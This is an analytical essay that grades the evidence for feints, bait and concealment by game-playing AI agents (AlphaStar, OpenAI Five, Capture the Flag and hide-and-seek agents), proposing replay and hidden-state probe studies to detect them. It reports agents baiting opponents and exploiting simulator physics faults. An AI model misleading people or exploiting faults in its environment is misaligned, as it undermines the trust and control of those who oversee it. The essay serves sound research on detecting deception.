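The professionals may also have lost some games because they had not seen such play before. Vanessa Volz, an AI researcher, told Rock Paper Shotgun (*Google DeepMind AI beats StarCraft 2 pros 10-1*) that AlphaStar's overproduction of Stalkers and workers was unfamiliar to its opponents, and that it was unclear whether the agent had out-thought them or merely surprised them. An agent can surprise an opponent this way without feinting, because a player can watch an army of Stalkers grow and still misjudge it if Immortals were a good enough answer in every earlier game.

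### The agent that chased a decoy

In the January demonstration, it was the human player, MaNa, who used a clear diversion. He was playing an exhibition game against a new agent that DeepMind had trained for seven days with an early camera interface, and he won. According to The Escapist, a games magazine, AlphaStar was marching a massive army toward MaNa's base when he flew a couple of units into the middle of AlphaStar's base. They could do some damage but were no serious threat, yet AlphaStar turned its whole army around. MaNa kept the army from attacking by flying his units away when it arrived and bringing them back when it left.

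The raid did real damage, so it was not purely a show of force, but it drew the response a feint is meant to draw. In terms of the feint game, AlphaStar was a defender that always responds, and MaNa exploited this by repeating the raid.

This loss is slight evidence against the claim that AlphaStar's agents feinted often. The exhibition agent had trained against the league that produced the agents TLO and MaNa lost to. If those agents had regularly used small squads to draw armies away, a defender that sent its whole army home would have lost often, and training should have weakened that habit. Seven days of training may have been too short for that, and one game can't show how common the habit was. MaNa's performance is grade 1 because the source is a spectator's account, though it can be checked against the recording DeepMind published.

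### Blind games against the public

For the October evaluation, AlphaStar played under anonymous accounts on Battle.net, the game's official online service. The finished agents were rated 6,275 with Protoss, 6,048 with Terran and 5,835 with Zerg, all at Grandmaster level, the top league. Scientific American reports that AlphaStar won 61 of 90 games against high-ranking players.

Vinyals and colleagues chose blind conditions so that opponents would play as they normally do. They acknowledge that these conditions do not directly measure how easily people could exploit AlphaStar if they played it repeatedly. They had to stop an earlier test of an agent from midway through training because its anonymity was compromised after 50 games. For the final test, they spread the games over several accounts.

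Any feint by AlphaStar is harder to interpret when it plays anonymously, because an opponent who meets it once and thinks it is human can only draw on experience with human players. A feint could succeed in these games because AlphaStar mixed its attacks well, or because it had an unusual habit that opponents would have noticed by the fifth game, and its rating would be the same in either case.

The professionals' comments suggest that AlphaStar had weaknesses. TLO, by then a co-author with its developers, wrote that the camera-limited version does not always catch everything when he attacks in several places at once. MaNa told DeepMind that he could still spot some of the system's weaknesses. In these comments, neither player said that AlphaStar used attacks in several places to distract him.

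### Where the feint claim comes from

Park and colleagues describe the feint in two ways. In one, it is a distraction with no attack planned behind it. In their summary, AlphaStar pretends to move its troops in one direction while secretly planning another attack. Confirming the summary's description would require evidence that AlphaStar had already planned a second attack, while confirming the distraction would require only evidence that the visible force was never going to fight.

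They write that AlphaStar's "game data demonstrate" its skill at feinting, which suggests counts or at least a particular game, but they name no game, player or map. For Cicero, the Diplomacy agent, they examined the game transcripts and give the number of the game they quote. Their only source for AlphaStar's feint is a Vox article by Kelsey Piper, published on the day of DeepMind's demonstration.

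That date limits which games the data could have come from. DeepMind released 11 replays with the January announcement, covering the ten victories and the exhibition. The games on Battle.net came months later. If Piper did report a feint, it probably came from one of those few Protoss games, played by a version of AlphaStar that could see the whole visible map at once, or from something the developers told her about training.

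Park and colleagues do not quote Piper on feints, so the claim still has to be checked against her article. The day after the article appeared, the blogger pbokelly (2019) quoted a passage from it in *StarCraft is a deep, complicated war strategy game*. In that passage, Piper describes StarCraft as a game of imperfect information and long-term choices and reports the lopsided result, but does not mention feints.

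Two surveys, published in August and November 2025, repeat the claim that AlphaStar used feints, and the later one adds a claim about false troop positions. This repetition does not strengthen the evidence unless someone has re-examined the games.

The developers' accounts do not support the claim either. Vinyals and colleagues describe no feint, decoy or bluff in the main text of their paper, its methods section or its extended data, and DeepMind describes none in its announcements of January and October 2019. Irpan and Vice, who both discuss the January games at some length, don't mention one. This is some evidence that AlphaStar did not feint, but it is far from conclusive, because these writers were interested in how strong AlphaStar was and had no particular reason to look for feints. For detailed strategy, Irpan refers readers to an analysis video by the commentator Dan "Artosis" Stemkoski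 and a livestream in which MaNa discussed the games. If either of them noticed a feint, he most likely mentioned it there.

The feint claim therefore gets grade 1. It may accurately describe something that happened in a game, but Park and colleagues give no description by the developers and no counts.

### What the replays could settle

DeepMind released the replays of AlphaStar's online games, including 30 games per race by the imitation-only network and 30 per race by the finished agent. A StarCraft II replay records both players' orders, and researchers can rerun it in the game to recover what each side could see at any moment. DeepMind obtained its imitation data from human replays in much the same way.

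A study would first need to define a decoy, before anyone looks at the games. For instance, a decoy could be a squad that moves toward an enemy base, comes into view and leaves without fighting, while the rest of the army attacks at least one base away within the next minute. A program could find every such event, and people could then check the events without knowing which side was AlphaStar, so that their expectations of it would not affect their judgment.

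For each event, the study would record whether an enemy unit saw the squad and where the enemy's army went over the next 20 or 30 seconds. Squads that crossed the map unseen would serve as a comparison. If defenders moved toward the squads they saw but not toward the unseen ones, seeing the squad probably drew them. The comparison would have to match squads by their distance from the enemy's base, because a squad that came closer was both easier to see and more dangerous.

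The timing of the orders would help to rule out a change of plan. If AlphaStar's main army set out for the east before the squad reached the west, the eastern attack can't have been a reaction to what the squad found there.

The next comparison is between the finished agent and the imitation network. If, hypothetically, decoys appeared in 9 of the imitation network's 90 games and 27 of the finished agent's 90, the gap of 18 would be strong evidence that reinforcement learning had made decoys more common, since chance alone typically produces a gap of about five in samples of this size. If the finished agent used decoys in only 14 games, chance could easily explain the difference.

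The two networks faced different opponents, though, because Battle.net pairs players of similar strength and the imitation network had an average rating of 3,699, more than 2,000 points below the finished agents. Stronger opponents scout more, and their games develop differently, so the number of decoys could change for reasons unrelated to training. Comparing the networks with the human players in the same games partly addresses this problem. If the finished agent sends out decoys no more often than its human opponents do, its use of decoys is ordinary for that level of play.

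Hidden buildings could be studied in a similar way. Researchers would list the buildings that AlphaStar placed away from its bases and check whether the opponent saw each one before it produced anything. AlphaStar might still have hidden a building out of copied habit or by choosing a bad site. Stronger evidence of deliberate concealment would be that it waited for an enemy scout to leave before starting the building, or built in remote places more often when a scout was in its base.

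Such a study could raise the feint claim to grade 3, or show that the supposed feints are too rare or too aimless to count as feints. It could not raise the claim to grade 4, because outsiders can't rerun the games with the squad hidden.

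## Dota 2 and Capture the Flag agents under limited vision

Unlike AlphaStar, OpenAI's agents for the video game Dota 2 did not learn by imitating human games, so any trick in their play is less likely to be a copied habit. OpenAI's researchers also trained probes to read upcoming moves from the network, which addresses a second problem with AlphaStar's record. The first agent, presented in 2017, played duels. The second, OpenAI Five, played the team game and beat the world champions in April 2019.

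### What Dota 2 players can hide

In Dota 2, two teams of five defend bases in opposite corners of a square map. Each player controls one hero, a character with its own spells. Small computer-controlled soldiers called creeps march toward the enemy base along three lanes, past defensive towers. Heroes earn gold and experience by killing creeps and enemy heroes. A team wins by destroying the main building in the other base.

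Fog of war in Dota 2 works much as it does in StarCraft II, and teammates share what they see. Players can extend their view by planting wards, which reveal the area around them. A hero who walks out of a lane disappears into the fog, and the enemy has to guess where the hero went. This allows ambushes called ganks, in which one or more heroes cross the map unseen and attack an enemy who has advanced too far.

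Some heroes and items also provide invisibility. The item Smoke of Deceit hides a group of heroes until they come close to an enemy, so five heroes can walk past a ward and attack a lone opponent. The other side can buy items that reveal invisible units, but those don't reveal heroes hidden by smoke.

An ambush like this is concealment, because the attackers give no false sign. It would include a feint if one hero appeared in the top lane to draw the enemy there while the other four gathered under smoke at the bottom. The game also has decoys called illusions, copies of a hero that look real to the enemy.

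### The duelling bot and its bait

OpenAI's *Dota 2* (2017) announced the duelling bot on the day it beat Dendi, a former world champion, on stage. OpenAI writes there that agents in this game must learn to "plan, attack, trick, and deceive their opponents". This statement describes what the game demands, not what the bot did.

OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017) reports that a bot learned to bait its opponents. Two days before the match with Dendi, the developers tested their latest version and saw it lose a lot of health during the first wave of creeps. They considered going back to an older version, but the rest of its play was excellent. They concluded that the bot was baiting the other bots, which had learned to attack when it looked weak. Further self-play removed the habit, because the bot learned to counter the bait.

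The developers at first mistook the bot's misleading tactic for a fault, whereas spectators usually mistake faults for tactics. The bot's reward included its health, so the bait immediately reduced its reward and must have gained it more later if training reinforced the bait for its effect. The bait stopped working once the opponents adapted, as a feint does in plain self-play.

The evidence is grade 2. OpenAI doesn't report how often the other bots took the bait or what happened when they did. More training would also have removed a plain weakness in the opening, though it would be odd for one to appear in a version that was otherwise so much better. Human professionals probably never faced the bait, because in that afternoon's match against the professional Arteezy, which the bot won 10–0, the developers used an older version for the first wave.

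The bait also shows that a player can mislead an opponent without displaying anything false. The other bots could see exactly how much health the bot had lost, but they misjudged what would happen if they attacked. The bait counts as a feint if the bot lost the health in order to draw the attack, but the developers' account doesn't make clear whether a counterattack was already likely when it lost the health.

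Another of the bot's habits looks like concealment. The professional player Sumail noticed that it cast its razes, spells that damage a patch of ground in front of the hero, from places the enemy could not see. OpenAI traced this to a rule its developers had not known about. An item called the magic wand gains a charge when an enemy casts a spell in view, and its owner can spend the charges to recover health. Casting out of sight denied the opponent these charges.

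Sumail's observation was correct. The developers' explanation raises the evidence to grade 2 but weakens the case for deliberate hiding, because the habit would help the bot even if the opponent knew exactly where it was. The developers could have tested this by continuing the training with wands that never gain charges. If the bot had still cast from out of sight, it would have been benefiting from surprise as well.

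The text of *More on Dota 2* describes no faked or cancelled attacks, but the post also includes match videos, where such a move would be easier to find.

Human players also tried to mislead the bot. The professional Pajkatt beat an earlier version by baiting it into a fight and then healing with a magic wand bought unusually early. The bot was generally good at judging who would win a fight, but it had never trained against an early wand. Another player tried to distract it with a rush of couriers, the units that carry items from the shop, but the bot was not distracted. AlphaStar's exhibition agent, by contrast, turned its whole army around in response to two units.

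### How OpenAI Five learned

OpenAI Five is five copies of one neural network, each controlling one hero. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes its ten months of training. The current version played against itself in 80% of games and against older versions in the other 20%, to guard against the strategy cycling that can occur in plain self-play. OpenAI estimates that the agent experienced about 45,000 years of play.

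The only human game data in OpenAI Five influenced which items the training script sometimes added to a hero's purchases, so an ambush or a feint by the system is very likely its own discovery. People still had some influence through the reward and the item-buying scripts they wrote.

Each Dota 2 hero earned 5 points for a win, 2.25 for destroying the first tower in a lane, and smaller amounts for gold and experience, and lost 1 point for dying. An ambush that ends in a kill is therefore rewarded immediately, which makes it far easier to learn than in AlphaStar's system, where the main reward came at the end of the game.

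Using one hero as a decoy is harder to learn, because the decoy takes the risk and a teammate gets the benefit. The developers dealt with this kind of problem through a setting called team spirit, written τ, which mixes a hero's own reward ρ with the team's average reward:

r = (1 − τ)ρ + τ × (team average)

Suppose a decoy loses 1 point by dying, which lets a teammate gain 2 points in an ambush. (The 2 is invented, and the example ignores other rewards.) The average over the five heroes is (2 − 1)/5 = 0.2. If team spirit, τ, is the weight on that average, the decoy receives −(1 − τ) + 0.2τ = 1.2τ − 1, which is positive only if τ is above about 0.83. The developers raised team spirit from 0.3 to 1.0 during training, so on these numbers training would discourage the sacrifice at first and encourage it only near the end.

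Another training setting worked against ambushes by penalizing early roaming. The developers assigned each hero to certain lanes and, until a randomly chosen time in each game, deducted points for every second the hero spent outside them.

### Restrictions on hiding and misleading

OpenAI Five played with 17 of Dota 2's 117 heroes, and its developers removed the items and power-ups that let a player control several units at once, including two sources of illusions, Manta Style and the Illusion Rune. Berner and colleagues wanted to avoid the technical work of controlling extra units, but this also removed the agent's simplest way to show an enemy something false.

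The agent also had limited control over concealment. A script chose which items to buy, following a fixed list for each hero with random changes during training. The agent's inputs included the shop's stock of Smoke of Deceit, but Berner and colleagues do not say whether the script bought any. If it never did, we could not use a lack of smoke ambushes to judge what the network could learn.

At each step, OpenAI Five received about 16,000 numbers describing everything its team could see. A human has to click around the map to collect the same information. When an enemy hero entered the fog, the agent's input kept the last observation of that hero and its age. A human opponent could therefore hide from the agent in the fog but could not count on it overlooking a visible hero.

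According to the system's change log, the developers removed what they call "cheating" observations on 18 August 2018, but they do not explain what these were. If the observations gave the agent information that a human player would not have, the ambushes that OpenAI reported from earlier games may have been easier for the agent than they would have been for people.

### Ambushes by OpenAI Five

Those reports come from June 2018, when OpenAI (2018) announced that the system had begun to beat amateur teams. The announcement lists tactics that the developers saw OpenAI Five use, including successfully ganking players who had advanced too far in their lanes, giving up its own safer lane to take control of the enemy's, and grouping its heroes to destroy towers before the opponents could organize a response.

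The ganks count as concealment at grade 2, based on the developers' description and an animation of one example. The June games excluded invisibility, so heroes could hide only in the fog. Wards were also unavailable, which made ambushes easier for both sides because neither could place them to watch the approaches.

The ganks alone do not show that the agent learned to avoid being seen. A better test would use the later version, which received the positions of enemy wards that its team had detected. If its heroes took longer routes around those wards before an ambush, but not on other trips, the detours would be strong evidence of concealment.

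Grouping up before the opponents can respond relies on speed, so it can work even if they see all five heroes coming.

### What players and commentators saw

Berner and colleagues warn that OpenAI Five's style is difficult to analyze rigorously, and they summarize comments from human players. According to these players, the final agent moved heroes across the map much more often than people do, attacked with badly wounded heroes when the risk was worth taking, and was quicker to use abilities that take a long time to recharge. Berner and colleagues report no comments about feints or bluffs.

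Some of these habits could easily be mistaken for deception. An agent that constantly moves heroes between lanes will often show a hero in one place shortly before its team attacks in another, even if the two are unrelated. A wounded hero who attacks may seem to be bluffing, but the enemy can see its health, so the attack doesn't imply a stronger hidden position.

Blitz, a former professional who commentated on OpenAI's matches, praised the agent's teamwork and said it played like "five selfless players that know a good general strategy". Rising team spirit should produce this kind of selfless play. Blitz did not credit the agent with trickery.

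The agent had a habit of buying back dead heroes early, which costs gold. Writing the day after the match with the world champions, Irpan (2019) was unsure whether this was a good strategy that people had overlooked or the bot was just "playing weird".

### Matches and the public arena

OpenAI Five beat a team of mostly former professionals 2–1 in August 2018 and lost both of its games at The International, that year's championship. After eight more months of training, it beat the reigning world champions, OG, 2–0 on 13 April 2019.

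The developers then opened OpenAI Five to the public for four days to find out whether people could exploit it consistently. It won 99.4% of its 7,257 games against 3,193 teams. The human side abandoned 3,140 of those games, some before play began. Excluding the abandoned games, OpenAI Five won 4,075 of 4,117, or 99.0%.

OpenAI Five's public matches were a harder test of predictable habits than AlphaStar's anonymous games, because players knew they were facing an AI and could try the same trick again. Twenty-nine teams beat the agent, winning 42 games in total. Berner and colleagues do not explain how those teams won, so the results don't show whether the agent fell for feints. They also don't show whether it used feints itself, since it could have won 99% of its games simply by fighting better.

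Despite its record against people, OpenAI Five was far from unbeatable. After the matches, its developers spent two months training a second agent from scratch with the final settings, and the new agent won over 98% of its games against OpenAI Five.

### Reading the agent's next target

Raiman, Zhang and Wolski (2019), in *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five*, looked for the agent's plans in its memory. Each copy of the network had its own long short-term memory. The researchers trained probes, which they call hidden state decoders, to predict later events from the contents of this memory at one moment.

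One set of probes predicted which enemy buildings a hero would help destroy, and another predicted which of the agent's own buildings the enemy would destroy. Others predicted kills, deaths, future gold, the chance of winning, and where a hero would go.

The training target for an event such as the fall of a tower was

y_t = max(γ y_{t+1}, x_t)

where x_t is 1 if the event happens on the next step of the game and 0 otherwise, and γ is 1 − 1/900. A step lasts 0.133 seconds, so the target is about 0.78 half a minute before the tower falls, 0.61 a minute before and 0.47 a minute and a half before. It stays near zero if the tower never falls.

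The researchers trained the probes on 34-second slices, many of which end before the event happens. For those, they worked backwards from the probe's own prediction at the end of the slice, so a probe can learn about events that happen after the slice ends.

Raiman and colleagues tested the probes on 1,000 self-play games and found evidence of planning 30 to 90 seconds ahead, a narrower claim than the "minutes" in the paper's abstract. That range describes the earliest correct predictions, so it doesn't measure how often a prediction is right. Predictions of the agent's own targets were most accurate about 10,000 versions into training, while predictions of the enemy's targets kept improving until version 56,000. The paper presents accuracy only in charts of recall (the share of real events that the probe caught) and the F1 score, which also counts false alarms.

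The probes also worked in the two games against OG. In the first, they predicted an attack on the towers in the middle of the map 55 seconds before the team was about to destroy them. In the second, they predicted an attack on a tower at the top of the map and, 27 seconds later, on one in the enemy base as well. When an enemy hero came to defend the base tower, they stopped predicting a continued attack.

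Berner and colleagues describe a moment in the first game that resembles a feint, though the simplest explanation is that the agent was trying to take a tower and gave up. Two of its heroes attacked the tower in the bottom lane until human heroes chased them away, and creeps destroyed it half a minute later. The probe's reading for that tower rose as the two heroes attacked and fell to zero once the defenders came.

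### Using the probes on feints

In a planned feint, the probe readings should differ from the heroes' visible movements from the start. Suppose two heroes advance on the top tower while the other three wait in the fog near the bottom one. If this is a planned feint, the probes for the three hidden heroes should indicate the bottom tower before any defender moves, and the probes for the two visible heroes should show little sign that the top tower will fall. If the agents changed plans instead, the readings would indicate the top tower first and switch after the defenders arrived.

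Searching for decoys is practical because each hero has its own probes. Berner and colleagues found cases where the probes predicted that most of the team would attack a building and one or two heroes would not, and in the replay those heroes were busy elsewhere. A search could start with such cases and check whether the enemy could see the absent heroes and whether they drew anyone away.

Self-play games would allow an even better test, because researchers can apply the same probes to both teams. They could look for moments when the probes indicate that the attackers are targeting the bottom tower but the defenders expect an attack at the top. If such moments were common when a decoy was in view and rare otherwise, the decoy was probably changing the defenders' predictions.

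The probes learn to predict whether a tower will fall, not whether the agent is trying to destroy it, so a sincere attack that is likely to fail would give a low reading, just like a feint. Adding a probe for where each hero will go, or whom it will attack, would help distinguish the two.

A probe could also predict an attack from what the agent currently sees, such as five heroes walking toward a tower, rather than from a plan in its memory. Researchers could train a second probe on the agent's current observations alone and check how much the memory improves the prediction. The useful cases are those in which the heroes' visible positions suggest one target and the memory suggests another.

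The results of Raiman and colleagues and of Berner and colleagues show that a probe can predict some of the agent's upcoming targets early enough to cover a short feint. Neither group applied its probes to feints, so these results are not evidence that the agent feinted.

An earlier probe, which OpenAI (2018) showed after the August match, predicted a hero's position only six seconds ahead, which would be too short for most feints. The same post describes the agent dropping wards seemingly in whatever direction it was trying to walk, because one part of the network chose both where to move and where to place wards. The developers gave each task its own part of the network. A spectator might have looked for a clever purpose in an oddly placed ward.

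### Capture the Flag from a first-person view

DeepMind's Capture the Flag agents had a much narrower view than OpenAI Five. Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues trained them on a modified version of the shooting game Quake III Arena, as described in *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (2018). The journal Science published the work in 2019.

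In Capture the Flag, two teams play for five minutes on a randomly generated map. To score, a player touches the flag in the enemy's base, carries it home and touches their own flag, which must be in its place. Players can tag each other with a beam. A tagged player drops any flag they are carrying and reappears at their own base after a delay.

The Capture the Flag agent received only the screen pixels from its character's point of view and the game points it had earned. It could not see behind itself or through walls, and it could communicate with its teammate only through actions in the game. An opponent standing around a corner was therefore hidden from it, intentionally or not.

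Jaderberg and colleagues trained 30 agents together. Each agent played with and against others of similar skill from this population, so it could not rely on one opponent's habits. Winning gave too little feedback for the agents to learn from, so each agent also had an internal reward, r_t = w(ρ_t), where ρ_t is the points from events such as picking up a flag or tagging an opponent, and w is the weight that agent gives each event.

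The weights w were learned too. Reinforcement learning made each agent better at earning its internal reward, while a slower process compared how often the agents won and replaced weak ones with altered copies of stronger ones, so the population kept the internal rewards that led to wins.

In a tournament on new maps, the Capture the Flag agents won more often than human players experienced in such games. Teams of two humans captured an average of 16 fewer flags per game than teams of two agents. In a separate study, two professional game testers, who could talk to each other, played against one fixed pair of agents for twelve hours. By the end they were winning only 25% of games and drawing 6.3%.

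The agents also had better aim and faster reactions. They succeeded in 80% of their attempts to tag an opponent, against 48% for the humans, and reacted to a new opponent in 258 milliseconds, against 559. When the researchers reduced the agents' accuracy to about the human level without retraining them, the agents still won more often than people, but by a smaller margin. Something other than aim was therefore helping them. It could be navigation, teamwork or positioning, which the test does not separate.

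### Is camping concealment?

Jaderberg and colleagues wrote a program that groups short stretches of the agents' play into types of behaviour without predefined categories. It found 32 types, including some the researchers recognized as familiar human tactics. In opponent base camping, an agent waits in the enemy's base for the flag to reappear. In home base defence, it guards its own flag, and in teammate following, it stays with a partner who is carrying the flag.

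The program also counted how often each behaviour occurred over the 450,000 games of training. Camping appeared early, and following a teammate became very common midway through and then mostly disappeared. Base defence returned toward the end, as the agents' internal penalty for losing a flag to the enemy grew. The main agents had networks with two timescales, a fast one for immediate actions and a slower one that helped them behave consistently over time, and only agents with both timescales camped.

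The counts are grade 3 evidence that the agents camped, but they don't show concealment, because they don't record whether the enemy saw the camper or whether staying hidden made any difference. Camping can succeed without surprise because the flag reappears at a place everyone knows, and an agent already standing there can take it before a defender returns, even if the defender knows the agent is there.

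Good positioning is therefore the simpler explanation. Camping would be concealment if the agent chose a spot hidden from the entrance, particularly one farther from the flag than other spots. The researchers have the game's full record, so they could check where campers stood and which enemies could see them.

A grade 4 test would settle whether hiding helps the agents capture flags. In half of the games, the program could draw campers as bright outlines that the defenders can see through walls. If the agents captured as many flags in those games as in the others, hiding contributed little. The defenders would need to train with the outlines beforehand, or they might not know how to use the extra information.

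Home base defence and teammate following are not obviously deceptive, because the agent is openly protecting its base or the flag carrier.

### What the agents knew about things out of sight

Jaderberg and colleagues also tested whether a simple probe could read facts about the game from the agent's internal activity. They used 200 yes-or-no facts, such as whether the agent's teammate had been in view recently. The agents had never received these facts as training targets.

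The probe scored 91% at detecting whether both flags had been dropped away from their bases, compared with 70% for an agent trained by plain self-play. The score is the chance that the probe gives a higher reading to a random moment when this is true than to a random moment when it is false, so guessing would score 50%. The researchers also found a single neuron that was active only when the agent's teammate was holding the flag.

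The game displays the flags' status on the screen, so the agent may know it without inferring anything hidden. The agent still has to connect the display with what it has seen and keep track of it, and the comparison with the self-play agent shows that this takes learning. Jaderberg and colleagues found that the network represented facts about the past particularly well.

The researchers also probed for at least one fact about the future, whether the agent would soon be in the opponent's base. A probe like this could help detect feints, for example when an agent walks away from the opponent's base while its internal activity indicates that it will soon be inside. They used the probes to measure what the agents knew about the game and did not compare the results with what opponents could see.

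An agent can know where a flag is without knowing what its opponents know. To test whether it tracks their knowledge, researchers could train a probe on the agent's internal activations to predict whether an opponent has seen it in the last few seconds, including from behind. An agent that could tell when it was out of an opponent's sight would have the information it needs to hide on purpose, but researchers would still have to check its movements to see whether it used that information.

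## OpenAI's hide-and-seek agents

In hide-and-seek, the score depends entirely on whether the hiders stay out of sight, whereas the Capture the Flag agents gained from hiding only when it helped them take a flag. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained agents at OpenAI to play hide-and-seek in a simulated arena full of movable objects, and six strategies appeared one after another. An autocurriculum is a series of new problems that competing agents create for each other as they improve.

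### The arena and the reward

One to three hiders play against one to three seekers in a square arena with walls, boxes and ramps. Agents can drag objects and lock them in place, and only the team that locked an object can unlock it. A game lasts 240 moves. Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools* reports that the seekers stay frozen for the first 96 moves, a preparation phase in which the hiders can run away or rearrange the arena.

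Nobody scores during preparation. After that, each hider receives this reward at every move:

r_t = +1 if no seeker sees any hider, and −1 if a seeker sees at least one

Hiders who stay out of view for all 144 remaining moves score 144, hiders in view throughout score −144, and each seeker receives the opposite score. Agents lose points for going too far outside the play area but earn nothing for touching a box or a ramp.

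The reward depends on lines of sight, not on what the seekers know. A seeker outside a locked room still loses a point at every move, even if it has good reason to think that two hiders are inside.

An agent's policy receives the positions and velocities of other agents and objects, but only those in its line of sight and within a 135-degree cone in front of it. The agent also has a sensor that measures the distance to obstacles on all sides. Each agent acts on its own observations and memory, unlike teammates in Dota 2, who share what they see.

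As in AlphaStar's training, the value function receives more information than the policy. According to *Emergent tool use*, OpenAI's blog post accompanying the paper, the function can use information about objects and agents hidden from the player. Researchers call such a function an omniscient critic.

### Six strategies in order

The first five stages below come from Baker and colleagues, and the count for the last comes from Quanta Magazine. The magazine reports box surfing slightly later than the paper does, at almost 390 million games.

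| Strategy | Team | Training games played when it appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Running and chasing | Both | From early in training |
| Building shelters | Hiders | About 25 million |
| Climbing in by ramp | Seekers | About 100 million |
| Locking the ramps away | Hiders | About 110 million |
| Box surfing | Seekers | About 380 million |
| Locking the boxes first | Hiders | About 458 million |

At first the hiders run and the seekers chase. A seeker's expectations matter most at this stage, because when a hider slips behind a wall, the seeker has to guess which end it will come out of. A hider that ran left in full view and then doubled back behind the wall would be feinting, but Baker and colleagues describe only crude running and chasing.

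Next, the hiders learn to drag boxes together or against the walls of a room, lock them and stay inside. The seekers can see the finished shelter. According to OpenAI's description of the rules, seekers cannot move during preparation but can still see, so a seeker that happens to face the hiders can watch them build it. A seeker that faces the other way later finds a closed ring of boxes. After millions of games in which hiders sat inside such rings, its training would favor treating the ring as occupied.

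The seekers respond by pushing a ramp against the shelter, running up it and jumping in. Hiders in a closed shelter can't see the ramp coming, because the boxes that block the seekers' view also block theirs. The seekers are concealed only by the hiders' own shelter, and Baker and colleagues do not report that seekers chose routes or moments that would keep them out of view.

About 10 million games later, the hiders begin to drag the ramps to the edge of the arena and lock them there before the seekers can move. In some games they take the ramps into the shelter instead. A ramp locked at the edge is in the open, but the seekers can't unlock it. A ramp inside the shelter is out of sight, but even if the seekers could see it, they couldn't reach it.

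The researchers expected the sequence to stop there. About 270 million games later, the seekers began to bring a box to one of the locked ramps, climb the ramp, step onto the box and ride it to the shelter, where they could see over the walls. Until then, leaving spare boxes unlocked had not hurt the hiders. This tactic, called box surfing, exploited that habit without deceiving them. The hiders eventually learned to lock every box during preparation, before building the shelter.

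### Faults in the physics

Box surfing is possible because the simulator lets agents move by applying a force to themselves even when they are not on the ground. An agent that stands on a box and grips it can therefore push itself along, and the box moves with it.

Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of 26 accounts of AI systems that surprised their developers, class this as breaking the simulator, in contrast to the shelters and ramps that OpenAI's researchers had hoped to see. They also describe how, in early versions of the game where the arena had no boundary, hiders grabbed a wall and ran backward with it forever, keeping it between themselves and the seekers. Dharna and colleagues write that the hiders would always win this way. According to the list of surprising behaviours that Packt Hub reproduces from OpenAI's post, it happened in rare cases. OpenAI's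 researchers fixed it by adding walls and a penalty for leaving the arena.

Hiders also learned to push a ramp into a corner at an angle that forced it through the arena wall, out of the seekers' reach. Seekers learned to run at a wall with a ramp at the right angle and launch themselves upward.

None of these tricks relies on an opponent's mistaken belief. A hider that runs behind a wall is out of the seeker's sight even if the seeker has tracked its exact position. The designers did misjudge the situation. "We were not expecting that to happen," Bowen Baker told Quanta Magazine about box surfing. But a developer's surprise is poor evidence that an opponent was misled, because the developer has assumptions about the simulator, while the opponent has only a policy fitted to earlier games.

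Surf defence is a sensible precaution against box surfing, which only the fault makes possible. The first four stages don't depend on the fault, and they are the ones later researchers have reproduced.

### How good the evidence for tool use is

Baker and colleagues measured how far agents moved boxes and ramps, and how often they locked them, across three training runs. These measurements show each change of strategy as it happens, so the evidence that the agents learned to use objects as tools is grade 3. Grade 4 does not apply because it concerns the effect of a misleading act.

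The sequence takes a lot of training. OpenAI reports that runs with batches of 8,000 and 16,000 (a batch is the amount of play used for each update of the weights) never reached ramp defence within their allotted number of games.

Other groups have found that the phases appear in the same order in a smaller version of the game, where one corner of the arena is a room with a door. *AutoDIME* (2022) used two hiders, two seekers and a "teacher" algorithm that chose the agents' training layouts. All four early phases reappeared, although the published progression comes from a single training run. Agents lost 10 points for leaving the arena or carrying an object out of it, which discouraged the running and ramp-removal tricks.

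Competition seems to have led the hide-and-seek agents to use objects purposefully. To test this, OpenAI trained agents without opponents, using intrinsic motivation, which rewards exploration. The program counted how often an agent had reached each state of the arena and gave larger rewards for rarely visited ones. In one version a state included only the positions of the boxes, and in another it included everything the hide-and-seek agents could observe. Both kinds of agent moved boxes around with no apparent direction, and their interactions with the boxes became less meaningful as the state grew more complex. OpenAI presents the comparison as qualitative, and it depends on how the researchers defined a state.

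To test whether the skills could be useful for other purposes, Baker and colleagues trained the hide-and-seek network further on five new tasks and compared it with a network pretrained on exploration and with one trained from scratch.

| Task | What the agent has to do |
|---|---|
| Object counting | Stay in place and report how many objects went left or right, out of sight |
| Lock and return | Find a box, lock it and go back to the start |
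| Sequential lock | Lock several boxes in an order it has to discover |
| Blueprint construction | Move boxes to marked places |
| Shelter construction | Build a shelter of boxes around an object |

The hide-and-seek network did best on the lock and return, sequential lock and blueprint construction tasks. In shelter construction it reached the same final score as the exploration network but learned more slowly, although its agents had built shelters in millions of games. In object counting it did slightly worse than the exploration network.

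OpenAI suggests that the agents' skills are entangled, so further training can't easily reuse one without disturbing others. If so, a hider that closes a shelter may have learned a long routine for winning this game rather than a separate skill of building walls. Marc Toussaint, a computer scientist quoted by Quanta Magazine, asked whether such work trains agents for one niche or aims to make them able to handle situations they have never met. The transfer results look more like training for one niche.

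The object-counting result is also relevant to concealment, since the task tests whether an agent keeps track of things it can no longer see. Training on hide-and-seek gave the agents no advantage over exploration, although the game seems to train this skill. One possible reason is that seekers had little need for it, because by the shelter stage the hiders were nearly always inside the only closed structure in the arena.

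### Blocking sight without misleading

A hider in this game can keep its body out of view without keeping its location secret. Only keeping the location secret is concealment in the strict sense. A shelter blocks the seekers' view very well but hardly conceals where the hiders are, because the shelter itself marks the place.

The OpenAI seekers earn no reward for knowing where the hiders are. Once the hiders have locked the shelter and the ramps, the seekers lose a point per move whether or not they know the hiders' location. In ordinary hide-and-seek, by contrast, a child who knows where someone is hiding has found them.

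*Accelerate Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Zero-Sum Games with Subgame Curriculum Learning* (2023) later came close to testing this directly. It trained two hiders and a seeker in the version with one corner room, and gave every agent the positions of all the others at all times. The hiders still learned to push the box into the doorway and lock it, and the game went through the same four stages. Because the seeker always knew where the hiders were, blocking the door can't have helped them by concealing their positions.

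In the corner-room game, the hiders always start inside the room and the seeker always starts outside it, so the seeker has little to work out, and a blocked door gives it no new information about where the hiders went.

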